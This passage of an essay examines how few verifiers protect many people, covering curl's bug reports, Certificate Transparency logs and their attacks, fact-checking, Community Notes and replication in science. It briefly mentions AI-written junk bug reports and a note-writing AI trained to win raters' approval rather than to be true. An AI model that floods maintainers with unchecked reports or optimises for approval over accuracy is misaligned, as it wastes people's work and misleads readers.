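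These figures give only the chance that somebody looks, and somebody who looks can still miss the flaw. Auditors who all use the same few models will tend to miss the same flaws. Someone planning a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils could also run those models on it before release, and keep revising it until none of them detected it.

### Who deals with the findings

Torvalds once told Raymond that finding a problem is harder than understanding it. The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, suggests that this is no longer true for many projects. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

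By then, Stenberg reported, about a fifth of the year's submissions were worthless texts written by AI, and only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability. Each submission occupied three or four members of a small security team for anywhere from half an hour to several hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 57 person-hours on false reports for each real flaw. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards to discourage people from sending in reports they hadn't checked.

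TrueBit's designers anticipated false alarms, so a challenger there has to put down a deposit and pay for the resources used if the challenge turns out to be wrong. But a stranger who sends curl a false report loses nothing. A deposit might deter careless reporters, but it could also deter someone like Freund, who found a problem by accident and had nothing to gain by reporting it.

AI tools can help maintainers when they are used well. In the autumn of 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used several of them to examine curl and sent Stenberg's team a list of possible problems, which led to about 50 corrections. Stenberg praised the work. Rogers knew enough to judge the tools' output, so he did much of the sorting before it reached the maintainers. Maintainers can also judge a report more quickly when it includes a demonstration they can run, much as a computer can settle whether a machine-checked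 proof is correct.

Even a genuine finding protects nobody until maintainers write a fix and users install it. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but it knew of no mass attacks.

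Inexpensive automated checking largely removes the worry that nobody will check widely used programs. It helps much less with small projects whose maintainers have no time to deal with the results. Collin was in that position when he accepted Jia Tan's help, and a maintainer with hundreds of new reports to answer has even more reason to welcome a capable stranger who offers to share the work.

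## Whether everyone gets what was checked: web certificates

Anyone who looked for the XZ Utils backdoor in the project's public repository would have been checking something different from what people installed. This can happen wherever a few people check on behalf of everyone else. Engineers have done the most to prevent it for web certificates, through a system called Certificate Transparency, which is also the strongest working example of a few verifiers protecting billions of people.

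### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure it is connected to the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. A company or public body called a certificate authority (CA) issues and signs the certificate after checking that whoever asked for it controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to a CA in its root store, the list of CAs it trusts.

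There are hundreds of these CAs, and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) calls each one a single point of failure. Even if the bank chooses its own CA carefully, the browser would also accept a certificate in the bank's name from any other CA on the list. An attacker who obtained such a certificate and could intercept customers' connections could pose as the bank and read their passwords without their browsers showing a warning.

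In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. One was for Google, and attackers used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which soon went bankrupt. At the time, Google had no public record to search for certificates issued in its name. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, which provides such a record.

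### How a certificate gets into the public record

*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) describes the procedure. The CA first drafts a "precertificate" containing the details of the planned certificate and sends it to several transparency logs. Each log returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The CA puts these receipts in the finished certificate. When a browser connects to the website, it checks for enough receipts from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it shows an error page instead of the site.

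Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* usually requires two receipts for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for one valid for longer. The receipts must come from different logs and from at least two log operators.

In December 2025 Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, found that 16 CAs had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most of these CAs had used logs that not every browser recognised yet. These were honest mistakes, but visitors whose browsers rejected a certificate still got an error page, even if they had never heard of Certificate Transparency.

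The system doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate. Log operators don't check whether a domain's owner asked for the certificate, and browsers will accept a false one that has its receipts. But to get the receipts, an attacker has to submit the certificate to a public record where the real owner can find it.

### The hash tree

A log can contain more than a billion entries. Logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, so that people can confirm an entry is there without downloading the rest.

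Suppose a log holds eight certificates, C1 to C8. The log's software hashes each one to get the digests h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring digests and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives a single digest, the root. Changing any certificate would change its digest and every digest computed from it, including the root. The operator regularly signs the current root, and each signature commits the operator to the log's entire contents at that point.

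To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has C3 can then do the rest:

1. Hash C3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, C3 is in the log. To fake this inclusion proof, the operator would have to find different data with the same digest, which is practically impossible. Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. The largest log listed in *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) held about 1.46 billion entries, so a proof would need 31 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

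The tree can also show that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries, using what is called a consistency proof. Suppose a verifier saved the signed root, h1234, when the log contained only C1 to C4. The operator now supplies h5678, and the verifier confirms that hashing the two together gives the new root. If the operator had altered C3 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root.

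### Who looks through the logs

Services called monitors download new log entries and search them for particular domain names. They can alert a domain's owner to a new certificate, but usually only the owner knows whether it is legitimate.

Anyone may run a monitor, but few have the resources to do so. Li, Lin and colleagues (*Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, 2019) calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs was growing by about 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. Ayer's database of all the logs takes up 51 terabytes. Most owners therefore rely on other people's monitors. Sun, Lin and colleagues (*Certificate Transparency Revisited*, 2024) knew of only twelve such monitors, two of which had suspended service.

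### How a dishonest log could hide a certificate

This assumes that monitors see the same log that browsers rely on. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes how a malicious operator could show browsers a copy of the log that contains a false certificate and show monitors a copy that doesn't. Consistency proofs don't expose this split view, because each party can check the log only against what it saw before, and the operator can add to both copies without deleting anything.

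Treitz describes an even simpler attack, in which the operator signs a receipt but never adds the certificate to the log. This can work because browsers check only the receipts. None of the major browsers Treitz examined asks for an inclusion proof, so an operator wouldn't need to keep a second copy.

Either attack would need a CA and two log operators, or their stolen keys. Chrome requires receipts from two operators, and if either were honest, the certificate would appear in that operator's log. But Treitz counts only seven operators that Chrome trusts, and some of them, such as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt, are also CAs.

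Treitz used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a simplified model. Treitz found that Certificate Transparency on its own reliably identifies a guilty CA only if the logs are honest.

### Checking the logs

A browser could defend against this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but each request would show the log's operator which website the user is visiting. Over time, the operator would learn the user's browsing history.

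Meiklejohn and colleagues, who worked at Google, reviewed ways around this problem. A browser could keep its own copy of the logs, but the digests of the certificates in the logs then in use would have taken up 185.6 gigabytes. CAs could put an inclusion proof in each certificate, but they would have to wait up to 24 hours for the log to add the certificate. That could be too slow for hosting companies, which promise their customers a certificate within minutes or hours.

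Another defence is "gossip", in which browsers, websites and monitors compare the signed roots they have received. Two inconsistent roots, both signed by the log's operator, would prove that the log had two versions. Hardly anyone does this. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a survey in which at most 0.015 percent of domains had set up what one such scheme needed. Treitz also shows that gossip does not remove the need to trust the logs. Comparing roots can expose two versions of a log, but not a certificate missing from both.

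Chrome instead uses sampled auditing, introduced in March 2021. Some users have agreed to share browsing data with Google, and their browsers send Google a random sample of the receipts they encounter. Google checks that the matching certificates are in the logs. Treitz proves that auditing of this kind can remove the need for an honest log, but only for certificates that someone reports.

Chrome samples only one connection in 10,000, according to Chrome engineer Chris Thompson in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), an exchange of messages with Chrome's engineers. Users who haven't explicitly agreed to share data get a more private version, in which the browser sends a report only if a certificate seems to be missing, and at most three reports in total.

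An unlogged certificate used in 50,000 Chrome connections has about a 99.3 percent chance of turning up in the sample, according to the detection formula. One used in 100 connections, for example to spy on a few dissidents, has a 1 percent chance. Joe DeBlasio, another Chrome engineer, says in the same exchange that the audits work well for finding unintended faults in logs but are not effective against a targeted attack. The audits had recently found that one of the logs called Sabre had missed its deadline for adding certificates.

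Google also checks the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that tests whether each log includes the certificates it should and whether its tree is consistent. Engineers take turns dealing with the problems it finds, and Chrome can stop accepting receipts from a faulty log.

A proposed new type of certificate would solve the privacy problem differently. In the design presented by Transparency.dev, the CA records the certificate in a log before signing anything. The CA and outside organisations then sign the log's root, and the certificate consists largely of an inclusion proof and these signatures. A browser could confirm that the certificate was in the log without asking anyone, and an operator would need the outside signers' cooperation to show browsers a separate version of the log.

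Meiklejohn and colleagues say the faults that led browser makers to drop logs were unintentional. They think it reasonable to assume that a dishonest operator would cheat only if it didn't expect monitors and auditors to catch it. This deterrence argument is weakest for an attack on only a few people, which the audits would probably miss.

### Symantec loses the browsers' trust

In September 2015 Google noticed that the logs contained a precertificate for google.com that it had not ordered. It came from Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec. Symantec said the precertificate had been an internal test and reported 23 such certificates. Google's engineers searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec then reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered.

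Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Ayer searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. That year browser makers decided to phase out their trust in Symantec's certificates, and Chrome finished doing so in October 2018. Symantec, which had been one of the largest CAs, sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

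Public logs made it hard for Symantec to understate the problem, because outsiders could check its account against them. *Certificate Transparency*, a guide from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, says the system has revealed problems at many CAs, often ones the CAs had not noticed.

The logs also help browser makers phase out a CA without breaking every website that uses it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says that Chrome sets a cut-off date and keeps accepting certificates issued by that date until they expire. Chrome takes the date from the logs' timestamps, so a CA cannot get around the cut-off by backdating its certificates.

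Symantec's case is good evidence of correction, but less clear evidence of deterrence. Symantec was careless, but no one has shown that it was trying to deceive people. Other CAs have seen the consequences of carelessness, but no one knows how many false certificates the logs have deterred.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that they were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address.

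Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour, but the others remained valid for nine days to more than three months. The certificates were in the public logs, yet nobody reported the problem publicly for more than eighteen months.

Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor, and admits that it should have caught the certificates itself. It says its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had no good way to filter the huge number of alerts about its own certificates, which is also why it had not turned on alerts for all of its domains.

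Someone mentioned the certificates on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two private reports and misjudged both. It began to investigate on 3 September, after someone reported the certificates on a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency. The same day, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that three of the certificates were still valid. By the next day, others on that list had found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle. The evidence had been public all along, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

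Most people were not at risk, because Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not trust Fina. Microsoft's root store and an EU trust service did. To exploit one of the certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina and a way to intercept the victim's connection. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done this. Microsoft started blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it.

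Cloudflare calls the discovery "lucky". Browsers require receipts from logs, but most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 do not, so those programs would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

### What monitors miss

A website owner who does look may not see every certificate. In October 2018, Li and colleagues searched five certificate monitors for all valid certificates for the 1,000 most popular websites, then compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. The best monitor missed 12.6 percent of the certificates, and the worst missed 52.3 percent.

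Sun and colleagues ran a longer test in early 2020, querying six monitors for about 4,000 domains every day for 52 days. The share of certificates that a monitor failed to return at least once ranged from 8.4 to 65.7 percent. Some of the missing certificates appeared later. The best performer, crt.sh, eventually returned every certificate, though this could take six days. Facebook's monitor never returned about 40 percent of them.

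An attacker could have exploited some of the 14 flaws the researchers found. Entrust's monitor treated capital and small letters as different, although browsers do not. An attacker with a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have impersonated Facebook, and a search for "www.facebook.com" on that monitor would not have found the certificate. Facebook's monitor lost certificates when it divided long results into pages. After the researchers reported this, Facebook limited each search to 10,000 results, starting with the oldest. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates.

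These figures are several years old and don't show how well monitors work today, but they show that an owner can search diligently and still get a false sense of security. Using several monitors helps, because they didn't all have the same flaws. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that the combined results of all five were probably incomplete for some domains.

A monitor can also send so many alerts that people stop reading them. Yang and Nakarikanti (2026) report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare now watches more than 650,000 customer domains. Until recently it emailed customers about every new certificate, including those Cloudflare had ordered for them, each of which can renew about six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off on all their sites and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The problem was going to get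 worse, because CAs and browser makers have agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

Cloudflare has now added a filter. It creates a new key pair for each certificate it orders and records a digest of the public key. When a certificate appears in a log, the monitor computes the digest of its key and sends no alert if it matches a recorded one. An attacker could avoid an alert by copying one of Cloudflare's public keys into a false certificate, but could not use that certificate without the private key.

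### Why so few verifiers can be enough

Browsers check the receipts automatically on every visit, so users can't leave this work to others, as Python programmers did with package signatures. A website whose certificate lacks receipts stops working in the major browsers at once, which gives its owner a strong reason to complain to the CA. But the check depends on updates, because Chrome stops requiring receipts if it hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days.

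The later step, recognising a false certificate, falls to someone with a strong reason to do it, which largely avoids the volunteer's dilemma. A false certificate for a bank mainly threatens that bank and its customers, so the bank can't expect other companies to look for it. The bank can also compare the log with the certificates it ordered, whereas an outsider has to guess. Zhang could tell that something was wrong with Fina's certificates because they combined Cloudflare's address with names such as "test1.hr", but a carefully made forgery might look ordinary to everyone except the site's owner. The system therefore gives little protection to a small website whose owner never checks the log.

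Browser makers, unlike individuals, can also punish a CA by withdrawing trust from it. Chrome had about 65 percent of all browser users in 2022, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, so losing Google's trust can put a CA out of business. This threat gives CAs a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter a hacker who steals a CA's keys, as happened at DigiNotar. It also gives a lot of power to one company, since Google also runs logs, audits them and decides which ones Chrome will accept.

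None of these protections worked as intended with Fina. Most of the software that used 1.1.1.1 didn't require receipts, Cloudflare wasn't monitoring properly, and Chrome and Firefox didn't trust Fina, so their makers had no trust to withdraw. DigiCert (2026) reports that Chrome's rules have since required CAs to record all their web certificates in at least one log from 15 June 2026, which should also expose certificates meant for programs that never check for receipts. But those rules apply only to CAs that Chrome trusts, so they would not have covered Fina.

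## Whether the finding reaches the people it concerns: fact-checking

When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, it protects everyone who uses the browser, even people who never hear about the decision. Fact-checkers investigate public claims and publish their verdicts, but when they find that a story is false, the people who believed it still have to come across the finding, ideally before they vote or pass the story on.

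### What gets checked, and how soon

The 2022 midterm elections in the United States should have been a favourable case for fact-checking, because the country has more fact-checking organisations than any other. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the election that spread on Twitter (now X) that autumn. The stories came from a project that recorded them as they appeared, whether or not anyone had checked them. For each story, two of the researchers searched Google, as a curious voter might, and kept any fact-check of that specific story from a credible and politically neutral source.

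Wack and colleagues found fact-checks of 63 stories, or 47 percent. Popularity made little difference, since fact-checkers covered only 54 percent of the stories that spread fastest on their first day. The type of claim mattered more. Fact-checkers covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting. Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers prefer claims that are easy to disprove. Anyone can compare a claim about vote totals with the official count, but it is much harder to test one voter's account of what happened at a polling place.

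Fact-checks also came late. The median story had been circulating for four days before its first fact-check appeared, and for about a third of the stories that fact-checkers covered, the first check took more than a week. On average, 79 percent of the posts about a story were already out by the time it was checked. The 63 stories that fact-checkers covered accounted for 52 percent of all the posts. These figures suggest that only about one post in nine appeared after its story had been fact-checked.

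Of more than a million posts about the 63 stories, only 12,510, or 1.2 percent, linked to a fact-check. About 4 percent of left-leaning users shared one, compared with 0.3 percent of right-leaning users. Most of the stories appealed to the right, but left-leaning users posted 80 percent of the fact-checks of those stories, mainly to each other. Replies reached right-leaning users more often, with 43 percent of those containing a fact-check going from a left-leaning user to a right-leaning one.

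These figures count posts, so they don't measure how many people read a fact-check without sharing it. The list also includes stories that were unsupported but not proven false, and fact-checkers may have had good reason not to check some of those.

### Who sees a fact-check

Browsing records give a better idea of reach but are hardly more encouraging. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) compared the audience for misleading articles with the audience for corrections. According to Wack and colleagues, fewer than 3 percent of people who saw an article containing misinformation also read the fact-check of it.

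Findings can also reach people through ordinary news. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied what Americans read online about Donald Trump's claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Only 9 percent of Joe Biden's supporters and 4 percent of Trump's opened a fact-check on the subject, and 1 percent of the participants accounted for 64 percent of all fact-check views. But 54 percent of Biden's supporters and 42 percent of Trump's saw at least one article that questioned the claims, so counting only visits to fact-checks understates how many people a finding reaches. Still, roughly half of the participants saw no such article, although the data exclude what they read in social media posts.

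Lavigne and colleagues mainly blame inattention, not stubbornness, when fact-checks fail to correct false beliefs, because most people read so little political news that they rarely come across a correction. In a January 2021 experiment, they showed some participants a shortened Associated Press fact-check, which lowered belief in false claims about fraud by 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It helped Trump's supporters too. Outside the experiment, though, Trump's supporters who saw an article questioning the fraud claims went on to see one that left them unquestioned within a week 34 percent of the time, twice the rate for Biden's supporters.

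### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

A politician might avoid making a false claim even if few voters would read the fact-check, because a rival could quote the fact-check in an advertisement or a party leader could hold it against her.

Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested this in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, an experiment before the November 2012 election with 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. They sent a third of the legislators three letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to control for the effect of being watched. The rest received no letters.

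Over the next eleven weeks, PolitiFact or a news report questioned the accuracy of 5 of the legislators who had received warnings (1.3 percent) and 22 of the others (2.8 percent). Nyhan and Reifler combined the two comparison groups because the neutral letters made no significant difference. The warned legislators appeared in the news about as often as the rest, which suggests that the letters had not simply made them keep quiet.

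The evidence is thin, with 27 cases in all. If the warning letters had done nothing, about 11 of the legislators who were sent them would have faced criticism, about six more than did. Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, meaning they tested only for a reduction. Their main result had a p-value of 0.028, so a reduction at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time if the letters had no effect. A two-sided test, which also covers the possibility of an increase, would double the p-value to about 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. For PolitiFact's ratings alone, the difference was not significant even on a one-sided test.

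The experiment also measured public criticism, which is only a rough guide to how many false things legislators said. They may have avoided criticism by making fewer specific claims, as Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the campaign, so each legislator's risk of being rated was small. The letters may have worked by making that risk seem larger, and fact-checkers don't normally send politicians such reminders.

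In *Fact-checking as a deterrent*, Ma (2023) tested a similar warning on legislators' Twitter posts around Trump's first impeachment trial. The warning drew on a new partnership between local media and fact-checking organisations. Ma found limited evidence that the warning made the posts more accurate, even where the partnership operated. This makes the earlier result harder to rely on but doesn't refute it, because the setting and the warning differed from those in 2012.

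### What politicians do after a fact-check

An Italian experiment used real fact-checks in place of letters. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one member who had made a false statement the week before, and then one of that member's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. It agreed to publish no other fact-checks of the 55 during the study.

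The ten politicians who went through this made fewer false statements afterwards than the others did. The drop was more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the normal variation, and lasted up to eight weeks. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers chose politicians who had just made a false statement. To account for this, they also looked at politicians they could have chosen in the same week but didn't. Those politicians improved too, but by less than half as much on average.

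The ten made fewer statements, and a larger share of them were too vague to verify. They did not replace their false statements with true ones. Something similar may have happened in the Indonesian villages, where the promise of an audit reduced theft but may have encouraged project heads to hire their relatives.

Mattozzi and colleagues also tested whether fact-checking one politician affected others who had only seen it happen. They advertised each fact-check online in the two postal districts around the parliament in Rome, so that other politicians would notice it. Members of the checked politician's party or parliamentary committee showed no sign of becoming more accurate. This result is discouraging for the hope that a few verifiers can keep everyone honest, because most fakers would have to learn from other people's exposure. But every Italian politician already knew that fact-checkers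 existed, so the experiment can't show how many more false statements politicians would have made without them.

Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that each further fact-check hurts a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters lose patience or because the politician hopes for a higher office that requires a reputation for competence. Evidence on voters is mixed. In *The Reputational Penalty*, Ausubel, Davies and Porter (2025) found in three studies about abortion that fact-checks lowered people's opinions of politicians who had spread misinformation. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) found in eight experiments during the 2020 US campaign that fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on their attitudes.

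### Notes attached to the post

X's Community Notes programme reaches readers more directly by putting the correction under the post. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which in practice largely separates left from right. It displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Everyone who sees the post after that also sees the note, whatever their politics.

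Most Community Notes are never shown to readers. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X displayed 8.9 percent of the notes that people wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never showed one. Some of those notes were rightly withheld, but many lacked raters. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health, 88 percent never received enough votes for a verdict. Opponents can also block helpful notes, because a note needs agreement to appear and even a small proportion of bad raters can prevent it.

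Notes that do appear are faster than professional fact-checks but still slow for social media. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that eventually got a helpful note took more than 15.3 hours to get it. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a similar estimate of 18.1 hours and compare it with the 6.25 hours an average post takes to receive half of its reposts.

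People share a post much less once a note is visible on it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, cites a study that found a 46 percent drop in reposts. Delay removes most of this effect. If reposting halves every 6.25 hours, only about 13 percent of a post's reposts are still to come after 18.1 hours. A note that appears then and cuts those by 46 percent prevents about 6 percent of the total. Real posts don't fade so evenly, and some keep spreading for days, so a note will sometimes prevent far more.

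Notes also affect the people who receive them. Another study that Miller and colleagues cite found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Deleting a post corrects the record, but it doesn't show that the author will be more careful next time. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that people who see notes go on to write more reliably and with less extreme sentiment. That is some evidence of a wider effect on conduct, although the gain in reliability could come from fewer honest mistakes, with no change among people who lie on purpose.

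### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to accept notes from AI programs run by outside developers. People still rate the notes, and the same algorithm selects which ones to display. In an early count reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center found that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, according to the online publication Indicator, eight AI contributors were writing just over half. The largest AI writer is X's own program, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues found that it alone wrote 52 percent of displayed notes in June.

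Much of the AI writers' work adds to what people were already doing. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI systems began writing them. In June 2026, no human had proposed a note for 42 percent of the posts that displayed one, and no AI system had proposed a note for 30 percent.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested the quality of such notes by running their own AI writer on X for three months. More than 42,000 people rated its notes and human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all found the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The AI did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, where it could rely on established sources. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is now the easiest kind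 of fake to make.

X nonetheless displayed only 13 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes on the same posts. The AI could start writing only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and attracted fewer ratings. The R Street Institute counted notes on all posts and found the opposite. X displayed 18 percent of AI notes and about half that share of human ones. AI writers can draft almost unlimited notes, but volunteers still have to read them, and the institute found that AI and human notes both waited about six hours for a verdict.

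Developers have tried to use the volunteers' time better. The Community Writer predicts which notes will win approval and deletes those that start badly, so it produces half of the displayed notes from 22 percent of the ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. X's AI model Grok drafts a note and revises it as volunteers rate it and suggest changes.

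Because so few programs write so many notes, a kind of falsehood that the Community Writer fails to detect could go uncorrected on many posts. X also trained the program to write notes that raters find helpful, which are not necessarily true. So far, notes that raters find helpful have usually been accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97 percent of them entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined.

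### Using one finding many times

False claims often return, and each new post normally needs a new note. Arora and colleagues looked at whether a note could be reused when its claim appeared on another platform. They searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in late May 2026 and found at least 140 of them, in 916 posts. Nearly half of those posts went up after the note on X had been approved, so Bluesky users could have seen the note immediately.

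Forethought's proposal for notes on misleading claims anywhere on the internet would need this kind of matching, which is not yet reliable enough to run unattended. Arora and colleagues' automatic system found about 70 percent of the posts it should have found, and about 27 percent of its matches were wrong. A note on the wrong post misleads readers, and a few such mistakes could lead people to ignore the other notes.

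### Meta's change of policy

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce a version of Community Notes. The measurements above come from X and may not apply to Meta, because results depend on how many people volunteer, how widely they disagree and how quickly they respond.

Volunteers also don't fully replace professional fact-checkers, because they use the professionals' work. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on already documented falsehoods are twice as likely as notes on other subjects to cite fact-checkers. The R Street Institute found that AI writers often rely on Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Some fact-checkers rely on Meta's money. Pagella Politica, for example, earns much of its income by selling content and services to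 companies such as Facebook. Meta's decision covered only the United States, but if Meta did the same elsewhere, volunteers and AI writers could have fewer findings to cite.

### What silence tells a reader

People who never check anything often rely on the absence of a correction. If they see a startling story and hear no objection, they may conclude that it is probably true because somebody would otherwise have exposed it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this kind of reasoning in "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now". The reasoning can be sound. If the president had died yesterday, every news outlet would have reported it, so a person who follows the news and has heard nothing can be confident that the president is alive. But it works only if someone would have discovered the news and reported it, enough time has passed, and the report would have reached the person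 relying on it.

Fact-checking meets those conditions poorly. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 stories, of which 100 are false. If fact-checkers cover 47 percent of false stories, as in the 2022 midterms, they will expose 47 of them. If the reader has an even chance of hearing about each of these findings, and nobody wrongly "corrects" a true story, she will learn that 23 or 24 of the stories are false. Of the roughly 976 stories she hears nothing about, 76 or 77 are false. When she hears nothing about a story, the chance that it is false is therefore about 7.8 percent, down from 10 percent.

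The table repeats the calculation with other figures from this section. The starting probability is 10 percent throughout.

| Share of false stories that fact-checkers cover | Chance that the reader hears of a published check | Chance that a story is false if she hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (all stories in the 2022 study) | 3% | 9.9% |
| 47% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 47% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 19% (stories about obstacles to voting) | 50% | 9.1% |
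| 100% (stories about improbable results) | 50% | 5.3% |

If only 3 percent of readers hear of a correction, as in 2016, not having heard one is almost no evidence that a story is true. It is even weaker evidence in the first few days, before most fact-checks have come out. A reader can get better evidence by searching for a fact-check herself, which brings her close to the third row, but more than half of the false stories would still have no fact-check for her to find.

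Even 47 percent is probably too high for most of what people read, because the 2022 list left out stories that hardly spread. Fact-checkers may never come across a rumour in a private chat group, so its members can infer almost nothing from the lack of a correction.

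## Whether being caught costs enough: replication in science

An anonymous forger loses little when a fact-checker exposes a fake. Scientists publish under their own names, and their jobs and grants depend on their reputations, so exposure should hurt them much more. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, a 2013 analysis, reasons that if science corrects itself, fraud "should ultimately be futile". Yet some scientists still try it. In one anonymous survey cited in the paper, 0.3 percent of 3,247 scientists in the United States admitted falsifying data. In another, 1.7 percent of 2,000 psychologists admitted it, and the survey's estimate of the true figure was 9 percent.

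How much exposure harms a scientist depends partly on what the verifier can prove, because a wrong result is not necessarily fabricated.

### Ways to check a paper

The simplest check is to rerun a study's original code on its original data and see whether it gives the published numbers. This catches coding mistakes, copying errors and misreported results. It can't show where the data came from, so invented data will pass if the arithmetic is right. When the authors have shared everything, the check may take little work. A more thorough version also tests whether the result survives other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a study led by a research network called the Institute for Replication, reports that its teams spent an average of 13 working days on this fuller check.

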